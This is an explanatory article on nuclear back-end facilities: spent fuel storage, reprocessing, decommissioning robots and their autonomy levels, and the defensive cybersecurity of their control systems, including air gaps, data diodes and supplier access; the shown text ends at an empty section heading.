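# Security of automated nuclear waste and spent fuel facilities

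## What are these facilities, and what has to be protected in them?

Spent nuclear fuel has been used in a reactor and is still hot and highly radioactive. The back end of the fuel cycle is everything that happens after the fuel leaves the reactor: storage, reprocessing, waste treatment, decommissioning (taking old plants apart) and disposal. Nobody can safely stand beside the most radioactive of this material, so workers move it from behind thick walls with cranes, mechanical arms and, increasingly, robots. Computers control much of that equipment, so site security, which used to rely mainly on fences, guards and vetting, now also includes protecting the computers.

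The world's reactors have produced about 448,000 tonnes of spent fuel, counting only the uranium and other heavy elements in it. Nuclear Engineering International reported this figure from a data tool of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. Reprocessing plants have taken in about 126,000 tonnes. The other 322,000 tonnes are in storage, nearly half of them in the United States and Canada.

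Most radioactive waste is only mildly radioactive. The IAEA estimates that, by volume, about 95 percent is low-level or very low-level waste (such as lightly contaminated clothing, rubble and pipework), about 4 percent is intermediate-level and less than 1 percent is high-level. The high-level waste contains nearly all the radioactivity.

### From the reactor to the repository

A fuel assembly is a bundle of metal tubes, around four metres long, filled with uranium dioxide pellets. A crane can carry a new assembly through open air, but after about five or six years in a reactor it needs cooling, shielding and remote handling, according to a 2006 US National Academies study of fuel storage. Operators therefore move it under water from the reactor to a nearby pool. The water absorbs the radiation and carries off the heat, but only as long as there is enough of it and the pumps and heat exchangers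 keep working. The cooling system must be able to handle a complete, freshly unloaded core on top of the fuel already in the pool, according to a review of research on spent fuel heat by Rochman and colleagues (2024).

Some years later the fuel is cool enough for dry storage in sealed, shielded casks that need no pumps or power. Workers load the assemblies under water, lift the container out, drain and dry it, fill it with an inert gas and close it. Heat then passes through the metal into the surrounding air. *Spent Fuel Heat Generation in an Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installation* (2018), a guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), cites the US legal requirement that a cask must shed its heat "without an active cooling system".

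Utilities chose dry storage for this passive safety, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *home and dry*, which puts the amount of spent fuel in dry stores at 106,000 tonnes at the end of 2024. Very little moves at such a site once the casks are in place. The long-term worry is that the casks may have to outlast their design life, because most countries are still decades away from a permanent repository.

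France reprocesses its fuel instead. The fuel first spends time in the reactor's pool and then several years in another pool at La Hague, in Normandy, according to La Radioactivité's *Spent fuel decay heat*. Then machines behind heavy shielding cut it up, acid dissolves it, and a chemical process extracts the uranium and plutonium. This leaves an intensely radioactive liquid, which the plant melts together with glass (vitrification) and stores in ventilated shafts. So one site handles solid fuel, acid solution, plutonium powder, liquid waste and glass. It also depends on a lot of running equipment, namely ventilation, filters, tank cooling, and instruments to check that too much plutonium never collects in one place.

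The bulkier wastes get simpler treatment. Operators sort them, compact or burn some, set others in cement, and fill drums and boxes. Safety depends partly on record-keeping, because whoever opens or buries a drum in thirty years will have to trust the record of its contents.

Disposal is the last stage, and no country has yet begun it for power-reactor fuel. Finland is the closest. Its government licensed the waste company Posiva in October 2026 to operate a repository on the island of Olkiluoto, 22 years after construction began, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). Posiva will seal the fuel in iron-and-copper canisters at a surface plant and place them in tunnels 400 to 450 metres deep in the bedrock, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026).

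World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports a limit of 6,500 tonnes of fuel in about 3,300 canisters, with at most 60 canisters a year, until the 2120s. That is about two tonnes of fuel per canister and, at most, little more than one canister a week. Posiva cannot start until the Finnish regulator has made a final inspection, and the company has given no start date. Once a canister is in the rock, it doesn't depend on electricity or software. The surface plant does, because machines there must lift highly radioactive assemblies out of their transport casks and into the canisters.

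Decommissioning teams are cutting up old reactors and laboratories, often with poor drawings and uneven radiation levels. The hardest places to decommission are the legacy stores, ponds and silos from the industry's early decades. Operators tipped fuel casings, sludge and scrap into them with little thought of getting it out again. Sellafield, in north-west England, has some of the best-known examples. Ageing concrete, water or inert gas, and constant monitoring keep these stores safe for now, but the only lasting remedy is to empty them.

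All of these stages use robots or other remote systems. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status, Barriers and Cost-Benefits of Robotic and Remote Systems Applications* (2023) calls such systems essential for high-radiation work. They range from machines that repeat simple motions to machines that plan their own movements.

### How much time the heat allows

Decay heat is the heat that radioactive atoms release as they break down. When a reactor shuts down, the chain reaction stops, but the decay heat continues and cannot be switched off. In the first seconds, it is about 5 percent of the reactor's previous power, according to the European Nuclear Society's *residual heat*. For a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 150 megawatts. If operators cannot remove this heat, it can break through the barriers around the fuel within hours or days and release radioactive material.

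The decay heat from spent fuel falls quickly at first. The National Academies describe a hundredfold drop during the first year after the fuel leaves the reactor, a further fivefold drop by year five, and another drop of about 40 percent by year ten. After that the decline is slow because the remaining radioactive atoms are long-lived.

A rough way to judge how quickly someone would have to react to a failure is to imagine each tonne of fuel heating one tonne of water from 30 °C with no cooling. The reactor row below assumes a core of about 100 tonnes, and the other rows use calculated values for fuel at the hotter end of the normal range.

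| Fuel | Heat per tonne of fuel | Time until the water boils |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor core, seconds after shutdown | about 1,500 kW | about 3 minutes |
| One year after discharge | about 17 kW | about 5 hours |
| Ten years after discharge | about 3.3 kW | about a day |
| Fifty years after discharge | about 1.9 kW | nearly 2 days |

Real pools hold more water than fuel, and the water has to boil away before the fuel is exposed, so the margins are longer. The one-year value may be too high by as much as two thirds, while the ten- and fifty-year values are accurate to within a few percent.

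The heat from spent fuel also varies with the fuel. The European Nuclear Society gives a figure of only about 2 kilowatts per tonne after three years. According to Rochman and colleagues, newer fuel tends to run hotter because utilities now start with more enriched uranium and keep it in the reactor longer, and some use mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium and gives off even more heat. For older fuel, calculations agree well with measurements. Across 1,490 published comparisons, the calculated heat was on average within half a percent of the measured heat, with a typical scatter of 6 percent. Nobody has published such measurements for whole mixed-oxide assemblies.

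The Swedish waste company SKB plans for spent fuel that has cooled for at least 30 years. By then, an assembly from a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, gives off 300 to 450 watts. Four of these assemblies fill a disposal canister, which weighs nearly 25 tonnes and gives off about as much heat as a domestic fan heater.

This slack is the main reason most back-end sites tolerate failures better than a running reactor does. If every computer at a dry store failed, the casks would keep cooling passively, and the staff would have days or weeks to fix the problem.

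There are a few important exceptions. The most obvious is recently discharged fuel, especially when a pool has just received a whole core. If this fuel lost its water for long enough, its metal tubes could catch fire, and the smoke would carry caesium-137, a radioactive isotope with a half-life of 30 years. Liquid high-level waste is another exception. It is hot, concentrated and can leak or spread, and its cooling and ventilation have to keep running until the plant has turned it into glass. In the legacy stores, the main problem is usually weak structures and uncertain contents rather than heat. Their margin therefore depends on the condition of the building, which is much harder to calculate than decay heat.

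### Four kinds of harm

A release of radioactivity, the harm most people think of first, takes more than a malfunction. Fuel pellets are a hard ceramic and vitrified waste is glass, so a release requires energy to break up the material and a path for it to escape. Liquids, powders and burning fuel spread far more easily, so the reprocessing plant and the recently filled pool need more attention than the cask yard. Protections against a release range from thick walls to interlocks, which are devices that block an unsafe action whatever the control computer commands.

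Theft is a different problem, and it threatens almost the opposite set of sites. A spent fuel assembly is hard to steal because it weighs hundreds of kilograms and its radiation would kill an unshielded thief. Separated plutonium is weapons material, and a small container of it can be carried away. American security rules, as the NRC (2026) summarises them in a proposed revision, guard against "theft or diversion", where diversion is the less conspicuous case in which material leaves its authorised use. Computer security matters here because operators who cannot trust their inventory records have no way to be sure that nothing is missing.

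Sensitive information can be lost without anyone touching a machine or nuclear material. Guard plans, transport times, building layouts and staff vetting files would help someone prepare a later attack. After such information is stolen, the site can change its locks and routes, but it cannot easily change a building's layout. Harm can also come from losing records. Finland's licence requires Posiva to preserve the essential data about its repository so that the state can have it after closure, and disposal is expected to end a century from now, according to World Nuclear News.

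The last harm, a long stoppage, gets less attention than it should. In June 2026 a drone hit the fuel reception building of Ukraine's central dry store, in the Chernobyl exclusion zone. World Nuclear News' *IAEA warning after drone hits used fuel facility near Chernobyl* (2026) reports serious structural damage, with casks of spent fuel only a few hundred metres away. Radiation levels stayed normal, but the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, could not say when the store would be able to accept fuel again. It had received its operating licence only the month before. A computer failure would look quite different from this wartime attack, but it could also stop work without releasing radioactive material. Such a delay is mostly just expensive at a modern dry store, but at a decaying silo it leaves dangerous waste for longer in a building that is getting worse.

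### IT, OT, safety, security and risk

Information technology (IT) covers a site's office computing, such as email, personnel files and engineering documents. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as cranes, fans, pumps and radiation alarms. The usual first concern with IT is keeping information private, but with OT it matters more that readings are true, commands are correct and the system is available when needed. OT also tends to stay in service for decades, and its owners cannot always restart it to install an update, for example while a crane is holding a fuel assembly.

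A cyber-physical attack is an attack on computers that aims to affect equipment or material. Causing a release of radioactive material through computers would require such an attack. Stopping work would not, because a site that loses its work permits or waste records may have to halt even if every crane still works.

Safety and security are easy to confuse, and several languages use a single word for both. Safety deals with accidents, such as those caused by worn parts, mistakes or floods, while security deals with people who intend harm. The consequences may be identical, but the reasoning differs. Two separate pumps will rarely break down by chance on the same day, and safety engineers can estimate how rarely, but an intruder might want both to fail and might wait for the worst moment. The two aims sometimes conflict, as with a door that should open in a fire but stay locked against a thief.

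Risk combines how likely something is with how bad it would be. In its simplest form:

risk = likelihood × consequence

Suppose a hypothetical site has a one-in-ten chance each year of a computer outage that costs £5 million, and a one-in-a-million chance each year of a radioactive release that costs £50 billion. The expected loss is £500,000 a year from the outage and £50,000 from the release, so by this measure the outage matters ten times more. Few regulators would rely on that calculation alone. An average is a poor guide to a disaster that happens once or never, and the one-in-a-million chance is the least certain of the estimates. If the true chance were one in ten thousand, the expected loss from the release would be ten times that from the outage.

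That weakness is worse for deliberate attacks, because there is no long record of failures to count and attackers adapt to the defences. Planners partly get around this by specifying in advance what sort of adversary a site must be able to resist (the design basis threat). They put most of their effort into the consequences, which they can estimate much better using physics and engineering. Similar reasoning lies behind the NRC's proposal to let stand-alone fuel stores run security programmes "appropriate for their risk profile". A yard of twenty-year-old casks and a tank of liquid high-level waste may face the same attackers, but a successful attack on the tank could do far more damage and would leave much less time to respond.

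## How much of the work is now done by machines?

Machines do almost all the handling of spent fuel and other highly radioactive material, but people steer most of them. Software that plans a machine's movements has barely moved beyond trials. People still do much of the work where radiation is low enough for them to enter, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Supporting the Implementation of Robotics and Remote Systems in the Nuclear Back-End* (2025).

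The agency published an earlier study, numbered 2022, in January 2023. The same expert group produced both studies. The group's purpose is to encourage the use of robots, so its estimates of their benefits call for some caution.

### Five levels of automation

Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose its next action without a person commanding each step. It comes in degrees, and a simple way to compare machines is by what the person still has to do.

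| Level | What the person does | Status at the back end, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct manipulation | Moves a mechanical arm by hand from behind a shielded wall | Routine, and the commonest form of remote handling |
| Remote control | Steers a machine while watching camera pictures | Routine |
| Pre-programmed sequence | Starts and checks a fixed series of movements | Routine for some repetitive jobs |
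| Supervised autonomy | Approves, or can stop, movements that software has planned | On trial |
| Full autonomy | Sets a goal and leaves the machine to reach it | Not in routine use |

Many machines combine levels of automation. An operator can switch between steering some robots and letting them run autonomously. With others, the operator steers while software adjusts the movement.

The 2025 study gives the example of a robot arm in a glovebox, a sealed box with a window for handling radioactive material. Engineers can easily set limits that keep the arm away from the window, but those limits no longer protect it if the arm picks up a long tool, which reaches further. Software that measured the tool with a camera could work out which movements were still safe and block the rest, even while a person was steering.

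### Machines that people steer

The standard device for handling highly radioactive material dates from the 1940s. The operator stands behind a shielding wall, looks through lead glass that can be 1.6 metres thick, and moves a mechanical arm by its handle. Steel wires, ribbons or chains carry the movement to a matching arm on the other side. Raymond Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, had a working version by about 1947. The Nuclear Energy Agency's 2023 study found that the vast majority of remote handling, in every country, still relies on devices much like it. Depth is hard to judge through the glass, but the arm is dependable, and a purely mechanical one has no software to attack.

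In 1954, engineers began replacing the wires and chains with motors and electrical signals, so the operator no longer had to stand next to the arm. Cameras could then replace the window. This kind of remote control is often basic. On a typical demolition robot, the operator moves each joint with a separate lever and judges from experience where the tool will end up. If there are several cameras, the operator also has to combine their flat images into one mental picture of the room.

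A remotely operated machine can still replace a lot of manual work. At Ågesta, a closed Swedish reactor inside a rock cavern, the decommissioning team could not lift out two tanks weighing about 80 tonnes in total. One operator cut them up from a safe distance with a demolition robot, while a second worker dealt with the waste.

Sellafield uses Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, to inspect and clean rooms that people could otherwise enter only in air-fed suits. In *Rise of the robots* (Davis, 2024), a Sellafield operator says that two people used to go in, with up to seven others supporting them, and that an hour's work could take four hours to prepare. Spot works for an hour before it needs recharging. It can carry an arm to open doors, so a team can send it to check whether a radiation alarm is real.

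Some jobs still need people. In December 2022 a diver entered Sellafield's 1940s Pile Storage Pond, the first person to do so since 1958. Divers worked there in shifts of up to three and a half hours, clearing sludge that contained decaying fuel, according to Ingenia's *The robots hard at work in the UK's most radioactive places*. Remotely operated submersibles have cleared some debris and sludge from Sellafield's ponds, but people are still more dexterous.

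The UK's Robotics and AI Collaboration, whose members include Sellafield Ltd and the UK Atomic Energy Authority, develops and tests robots at a centre in Whitehaven, near the Sellafield site. In 2026 the centre gained a room with a 360-degree display, where up to ten people can walk through a digital copy of a building before work starts and see live pictures from robots on the site. World Nuclear News' *Immersive environment to accelerate UK nuclear decommissioning* (2026) reports a forecast that the room will cut the time workers spend in hazardous areas by up to 40 percent. The room gives people a better view of the work but doesn't make the robots more autonomous.

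Japan is also using remote control to clear Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down in 2011. The No. 2 reactor building escaped the explosions that wrecked neighbouring buildings, but radiation around its fuel pool is high. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), made an opening in the wall and began removing the fuel in June 2026. Crews use three remote-controlled cranes to load the fuel assemblies into a cask and take it out through the opening. They first practised with dummy assemblies of almost the same shape and weight, according to Jiji Press' *Fuel Removal at Fukushima Reactor Going Smoothly* (2026).

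By mid-August TEPCO had removed 28 unused assemblies and seven of the 587 spent ones, according to the Japan Times' *Tepco begins removal of radioactive spent fuel from Fukushima No. 2 reactor* (2026). It planned to pause in October to check equipment and make room in the pool that receives the fuel. It hopes to finish by March 2029, the end of Japan's fiscal 2028.

The melted fuel is a much harder problem. The three reactors contain 880 tons of debris, according to *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (Ida, 2026). TEPCO has so far removed about 0.9 grams in two attempts, roughly a billionth of the total. On 2 October 2026 it put a robotic arm into the No. 2 reactor's containment vessel to investigate for about six months, according to *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (Jiji Press, 2026). The work includes cutting away rails and cables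 with high-pressure water and making a 3D survey. TEPCO expects to collect its next sample, probably several grams, in 2027.

Dry stores need far less handling, but their owners still have to check the canisters for corrosion and damage. At San Onofre, a closed Californian plant, a canister became misaligned in 2018 while workers were lowering it into storage, which raised the question of whether loading had scratched the others. The owner sent a crawler with a camera into the narrow space around eight loaded canisters and inspected 98 percent of their outer surface. From the crawler's measurements, the owner calculated that any scratches would almost certainly be shallower than the engineering code allows. NRC staff checked the analysis and agreed.

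The crawler avoided the need to pull a canister out, which would have exposed workers to radiation and might have caused new scratches. The owner expects to inspect two canisters every five years and an electrically heated dummy canister every two and a half years. These robots are therefore part of normal maintenance at San Onofre, but they are rarely in use.

### Machines that repeat a programme

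A fixed programme suits work that is the same every time. One example is the Pile Fuel Cladding Silo, a waste store from the 1950s and one of the ageing buildings that Sellafield is trying to empty. KUKA, a robot manufacturer, built two robot cells for the job. Dave Burns, who leads the company's nuclear projects, described the process to Davis:

1. The robot removes the bolts from the lid of a waste container.
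2. The container goes off to be filled and then comes back.
3. The robot puts the bolts back, tightens each one to a set torque (turning force) and records the value. Some waste container lids have as many as 48 bolts. If a bolt goes in crooked or does not reach the right torque, an alarm calls for a person to investigate.
4. The robot takes a clean swab from a cassette and wipes the container. A flexible tool keeps the pressure constant.
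5. The robot holds the swab up to a radiation detector, to check that the container is clean enough to go to a store.

Burns argues that people miss bolts or leave them loose because they find this work boring. That is plausible, but he is also selling an alternative to manual work. Only one of the two cells was in use in December 2024.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's 2025 study includes an account by Sellafield staff of a KUKA robot that does the same unbolting and rebolting task, although it does not name the building. The robot follows a path that engineers have taught it. An operator starts each operation and confirms that it has worked, and the study states that there is "no real autonomy". At the time of the account, the robot had completed only a limited number of boxes, and several attempts had failed. The staff thought the problem was too much variation in the size of the boxes and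 lids, not the robot itself. Its fixed programme works only if every lid is in the expected position, so it cannot adjust to a slightly misshapen lid as a person would.

Automated waste sorting avoids this problem because it handles loose material, whose exact shape hardly matters. At Dessel, in Belgium, the owners of a former fuel factory had to check about 38,000 tonnes of excavated soil before they could release the site. A conveyor belt carried the soil past radiation detectors, and the system automatically separated what was clean enough to release. It sorts without human approval, but it applies a fixed rule, so it still belongs with the pre-programmed machines. Compared with 20 ordinary measuring units, it cost 29 percent less to buy and half as much to run, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's 2023 study.

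Mixed waste is much harder for machines to handle. A legacy store may hold rubber gloves, broken concrete, metal and asbestos in one heap, which a machine repeating fixed movements cannot sort. Operators mostly pick through it slowly by remote control.

Some jobs are shared between a person and a program. At the Bohunice plant in Slovakia, engineers cut up six steam generators, which are large, heavily contaminated heat exchangers. An operator positioned the cutting tool and a programmed routine made the cut. The special tools reduced cutting time by 15 to 25 percent. The 2023 study describes reprocessing as largely automated, but repairs inside the shielded cells still need skilled operators.

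Deep repositories will also need remote machines to handle the canisters. The same study lists other jobs that robots could do underground, including sealing filled chambers, checking containers and fighting fires. Remote emplacement of spent fuel from power reactors is still only planned. Finland's newly licensed repository, Onkalo, has not yet taken any fuel. France is further behind. Its national waste agency, Andra, applied in January 2023 to build Cigéo, a repository for high-level and long-lived waste.

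### Machines that plan their own movements

The best-documented trial of autonomy took place in 2017 at Springfields, a nuclear site in north-west England. Researchers from the University of Birmingham and the UK's National Nuclear Laboratory used a robot arm with a powerful laser to cut contaminated steel inside a shielded cell. A depth camera scanned the object, an operator chose two points on it, and software calculated the cutting path between them. In a version demonstrated in 2022, the operator watches a virtual robot make the cut before deciding whether to let the real one proceed.

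The Nuclear Energy Agency's 2023 study calls this system "fully autonomous" and describes it as probably the first to control a robot arm autonomously in a radioactive environment. The 2025 study calls the same work "semi-autonomous". The later description is better because a person chose where to cut and could switch off the laser at any time. The concrete cell was also much stronger than the robot, so a calculation error could not have made the arm break through the wall.

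The same university worked on waste sorting with European partners. At a test site in Workington, near Sellafield, a robot arm autonomously determined how to grip and pick up pieces of non-radioactive imitation waste.

Japan has the most ambitious plans. In August 2026 the newspaper Nikkei reported that the government and TEPCO planned to form a consortium before the end of the year on the use of AI-controlled robots and drones at Fukushima Daiichi. They expected AI start-ups, manufacturers and universities to join, according to a Korean summary by Kim (2026), *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*. The candidates for development are drones to survey the buildings, robots to collect data, and arms to cut up and remove pipes.

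These machines would prepare for the main retrieval of debris, which TEPCO plans to start at the No. 3 reactor in fiscal 2037. Radiation makes it hard for workers to enter the building to survey it or clear obstacles. Japan's economy ministry intends to set aside about 400 billion yen in related funding. The consortium's first task is to discuss how to use such robots, so working machines are still a long way off.

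### Why operators adopt robots

Safety is the usual reason for choosing a robot, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's 2023 study. Cost matters too. A car factory can pay for a robot by making more cars, but a clean-up project has almost nothing to sell, so its robots have to pay for themselves through savings on wages, time, protective clothing and waste.

The agency's 2025 study compares manual and robotic methods for three jobs. Each dose in the table is the total for all workers, in person-millisieverts. For comparison, one person typically receives two or three millisieverts a year from natural sources.

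| Job | Workers, manual and robotic | Cost, manual and robotic | Total dose, manual and robotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 40,000 tonnes of bulk waste | 60 and 4 | €28.4 million and €13.2 million | 252 and 17 |
| Removing radioactive parts from a Norwegian reactor | 30 and 10 | €3.05 million and €3.18 million | 25 and 1.8 |
| Cutting up the tanks at Ågesta | 10 and 2 | €368,000 and €290,000 | 7.8 and 1.0 |

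The robotic totals for waste sorting are recalculated from the study's entries because the study's sums are slightly wrong. The waste-sorting comparison is an illustration based on a nearly real case, and the Norwegian comparison comes from project planning.

Most of the benefit comes from employing fewer people. In the sorting example, the study assumes that each worker receives 1.2 millisieverts a year with either method. The total dose falls by 93 percent only because the number of workers falls from 60 to four, and the wage bill falls for the same reason.

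In the Norwegian example, by contrast, the robots cost €125,000 more than manual work but reduce the dose, at roughly €5,000 for each person-millisievert avoided. The extra expense is worthwhile if the operator is willing to pay that much to reduce exposure.

Labour shortages may become a stronger reason to use machines. By 2025 the industry had fully decommissioned only about 20 nuclear power plants, and it expects to shut down several hundred more in the coming decades. All those projects will compete for the same trained workers.

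### What holds adoption back

In the expert group's 2020 survey of people in the field, the obstacle respondents stressed most was reluctance to be the first to use a new machine. The Nuclear Energy Agency's 2023 study calls this a "race to second place", because operators are keen on a robot once another nuclear site has shown that it works. Respondents also felt that they knew too little about reliability and running costs. Few worried about job losses, but the survey received only 47 responses, and according to the study, the workers most likely to lose their jobs may not have been among the respondents.

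Robots are also difficult to get approved. The 2025 study of ten cases found that a robot can rarely get a single approval for every use, because the same arm might be harmless in one room and dangerous in another. Developers often approach the regulator only after making the important design choices. The study attributes regulators' caution to a sound safety culture rather than a bias against new technology, though it acknowledges that ten cases is a small sample.

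Adopting robots can be slow, as one of the ten cases shows. Norway's Institute for Energy Technology wanted to use the Spot robot in decommissioning the Halden research reactor, and eventually to let it survey the building autonomously. At the time of the study, the team had taken it only into a small part of the building, for publicity. The site did not allow wireless data transfer, so the robot had to trail a long cable, which was itself a hazard. The regulator had no guidelines for robots, and the site's operators were unsure where they could let it go.

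Benkrid, Zahra and colleagues at the same institute describe further obstacles in *Digital Transformation of the Nuclear Industry* (2025). They report that a robot that works well in another industry often needs new parts that can withstand radiation, and must then be tested again. Developers may have to repeat the tests for each country's regulator, so many projects stay at the pilot stage for a long time. The paper also lists cybersecurity as an obstacle.

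When a robot breaks down, radiation may prevent anyone from going in to fix it, so designers add spare motors or tie on a rope to drag it out. Some manufacturers keep repair information to themselves and replace whole units when a small part fails, so at a nuclear site the discarded unit may be radioactive waste.

The first robots to enter the melted reactors at Fukushima failed because their designers had not prepared them for the extreme radiation there. At low and medium levels, however, ordinary robots can work without trouble in places where a person should not stay for more than ten minutes, according to Dave Megson-Smith, a robotics researcher at the University of Bristol whom Ingenia interviewed. He is more concerned about navigation, because radiation can blur the camera pictures that the software relies on.

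Megson-Smith expects AI to assist human operators for about a decade, then do more of the work for five to ten years while a person watches with a stop button. He expects full autonomy only after that. The 2023 study also predicted that people would stay in control for the next two decades, with growing help from AI. Better AI could speed this up, but both forecasts also depend on how long it takes to build a record of safe operation, which cannot be hurried much. If the forecasts are right, people will still be supervising the robots when TEPCO starts its main retrieval of debris in 2037.

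## Which parts of an automated facility are exposed?

When motors, cameras and stored programmes replace the steel wires of a mechanical arm, a facility has an attack surface, meaning all the points where an unauthorised person could reach or influence its computers. Many of these points exist in any modern factory, but a few exist only because people cannot go near the material and must use machines to view and handle it.

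Specialists judge each point by three properties. Availability means a system works when someone needs it, integrity means its data and commands are correct, and confidentiality means only authorised people can read them. The table shows how losing each one typically affects work at a waste or spent fuel site.

| Exposed part | Availability lost | Integrity lost | Confidentiality lost |
|---|---|---|---|
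| Links between office and control networks | Planners and head office lose current data | Staff act on false reports or work orders | Operating data could help someone plan an attack |
| Removable media | Updates and data transfers have to wait | Bad files enter a control system | Outsiders read the files on a lost device |
| Suppliers' remote maintenance | Repairs wait for a visit | Equipment runs with the wrong settings | Outsiders learn about faults and settings |
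| Bought-in hardware and software | Equipment stands idle for want of a part or update | A component does something its buyer did not expect | Design details leak from the supplier |
| Communication with mobile robots | The robot stops, perhaps where nobody can fetch it | The robot makes a movement that nobody ordered | Outsiders see inside the building |
| Sensors and cameras | The operator has to stop work | The operator acts on a false picture | Outsiders see the work and the guards' routines |
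| Digital models of the plant | Planning and rehearsals stop | Crews prepare for the wrong conditions | Outsiders learn the building's layout |
| Inventory records | The site cannot accept or send out material | Nobody notices missing or misplaced material | Outsiders learn what is stored where |

For equipment, a loss of integrity is usually worse than a loss of confidentiality or availability. The IAEA's *Computer Security of Instrumentation and Control Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2018) ranks an unnoticed change as the worst result of an attack on a control system, followed by strange behaviour that the operator can see and then outright failure. For example, staff might use a detector to check containers for contamination before they leave a shielded cell. If the detector breaks, the staff stop sending containers out, but if it reads slightly low, they may send out contaminated ones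 for months.

The IAEA's guidance is not binding, but most member states draw on it for their own rules. A companion IAEA guide, *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (2021), covers suppliers as well as operators and applies to every stage of a facility's life, including decommissioning. Both guides repeat a recommendation to protect the computers used for nuclear safety, physical protection (such as alarms and door controls) and nuclear material accounting.

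The basic method is to divide systems into zones. Engineers first work out what could happen if each system failed or did something unintended, and give it a security level to match. They then group systems with similar needs into a zone and control the data that cross its boundary. Everything in the zone gets the protection its most important system requires. A simple communication device therefore needs very strict protection if it shares a zone with a safety system.

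### Links to the outside

Links between office and control networks let people monitor the machinery remotely. Head offices want performance data, regulators may need a quick diagnosis after a malfunction, and suppliers want to watch for faults. *Cyber Security at Civil Nuclear Facilities* (Baylon, Brunt and Livingstone, 2015) found that in most cases these groups only need to receive data.

A data diode is the strongest protection for a control network that has to send data out. It shines a laser through an optical fibre to a receiver that cannot transmit back, so data can leave the network but nothing can enter. Some nuclear facilities used only a firewall, which filters traffic by rules. This is weaker because someone who gets into the firewall can change the rules.

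A diode doesn't help when work orders or software updates have to enter the control network. For two-way links, Benjamin and Hoff (2025) recommend monitoring traffic between office and control networks. They wrote their white paper, *Threats & Risks to the United Kingdom's Civil Nuclear Sector*, for Dragos, an industrial security company, at the request of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). A shorter version, *Emerging Cybersecurity and Information Assurance Threats & Risks for the Civil Nuclear Sector*, also recommends choke points, so that all data pass through a few places that staff can watch.

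Remote maintenance lets a supplier's engineers diagnose faults or change settings from their own office. This is convenient for a site with a few unusual machines that only the supplier understands, but it makes the site's security depend partly on the supplier's. The IAEA counts a supplier's staff as potential insiders if they have authorised access, even if they never visit the site. It wants operators to write security requirements into the contract and to have suppliers audited.

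The IAEA's control-system guide also notes that designers who consider security from the start may be able to leave out remote access. Where a site needs it, Benjamin and Hoff recommend requiring more than one proof of identity, sending every session through a single well-defended gateway and recording what the user does.

Removable media, such as USB sticks, carry updates in and data out where there is no network link. The IAEA advises operators to restrict each device to one zone or a fixed set of zones, and Baylon and colleagues recommended blocking unused ports and banning personal devices from control rooms. These rules cost little, but they depend on staff following them even when in a hurry. Benjamin and Hoff expect controls on removable media to reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

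### The argument over air gaps

The nuclear industry's main defence against hackers was traditionally the air gap, which means that a system has no network connection to the outside world. In an 18-month project for Chatham House, a policy institute in London, Baylon and colleagues studied how well this defence was still working. They interviewed 30 specialists from countries including the United States, France, Japan and Russia, and held three expert meetings. They focused mostly on power plants, but many waste facilities are the same age and went through the same changes.

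The study describes three kinds of protection that older plants had enjoyed more or less by accident:

- **Antiquity.** The functions of early equipment were built into its wiring, so anyone who wanted to change them had to go to the machine and alter the circuit.
- **Obscurity.** Control systems varied so much that an attacker would have had to study each plant separately.
- **Isolation.** The control system had no connection to the internet.

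By 2015 manufacturers no longer made the old non-programmable parts, so operators were replacing them with programmable ones. Since the 1990s plants had increasingly combined their control systems with networks that ran ordinary commercial operating systems. The number of connections had also grown, and some were missing from plants' own network diagrams because contractors had installed them for short jobs and then forgotten them.

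Baylon and colleagues called it a "pervading myth" that nuclear facilities are air-gapped. Some of the confusion arose because people had begun to use "air gap" for sites with a one-way link.

The interviews are good evidence that such connections existed, but they cannot establish how common the connections were. The study interviewed 30 people, all quoted anonymously, rather than surveying facilities, and it is now 11 years old.

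*Cybersecurity of the civil nuclear sector* (Dias, Hakmeh and Messmer, 2024), a later Chatham House paper, concluded that in some respects the industry was "still playing catch-up". The operator of Sellafield had pleaded guilty to cybersecurity offences the month before the paper was published. The 2015 study had treated obscurity as a protection that was wearing off, whereas the 2024 paper lists reliance on it as a weakness in its own right. Dias and colleagues also found that air gaps are often impossible for small modular reactors, a new type of reactor that some companies intend to run remotely with nobody on site.

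That last finding applies less well to waste and spent fuel. Operators in remote handling are often just on the other side of a thick wall from the equipment. A control room can operate a crane through a dedicated cable, so a waste site can use a lot of remote-controlled machinery and still keep its air gap. The air gap becomes harder to keep when someone off site wants live data, or when a machine needs frequent help from its manufacturer.

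The IAEA warns that operators who rely on an air gap alone tend to neglect measures to detect and recover from an attack, so a single failure may compromise the system. In the same guide, the IAEA accepts that old equipment may have to rely more on isolation than modern equipment does, because owners often cannot add better protection, but it asks them to use other safeguards as well.

Government advice has since moved towards managing connections. In January 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies in several other countries published eight principles for connecting operational technology (OT). The UK NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* tells owners to limit each connection's exposure, strengthen the boundary around the control network, log all traffic and prepare a plan for isolating the system. The New Zealand NCSC's *Secure connectivity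 principles for operational technology (OT)* (2026) describes the principles as goals rather than minimum requirements, and says they apply to existing systems as well as new ones. The concern, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), is that many OT systems were built to be safe and reliable, with little thought for cybersecurity.

An isolation plan keeps some of the benefit of an air gap, since staff can cut the outside connection when they suspect trouble. The plan is more useful at a site that can work without that connection. Cutting it would barely affect a dry store, but a waste-sorting plant that relied on its supplier for daily support might have to shut down. A permanent air gap still makes sense for systems that nobody outside needs to reach, provided that staff also monitor activity on those systems.

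### Shared control systems and bought-in parts

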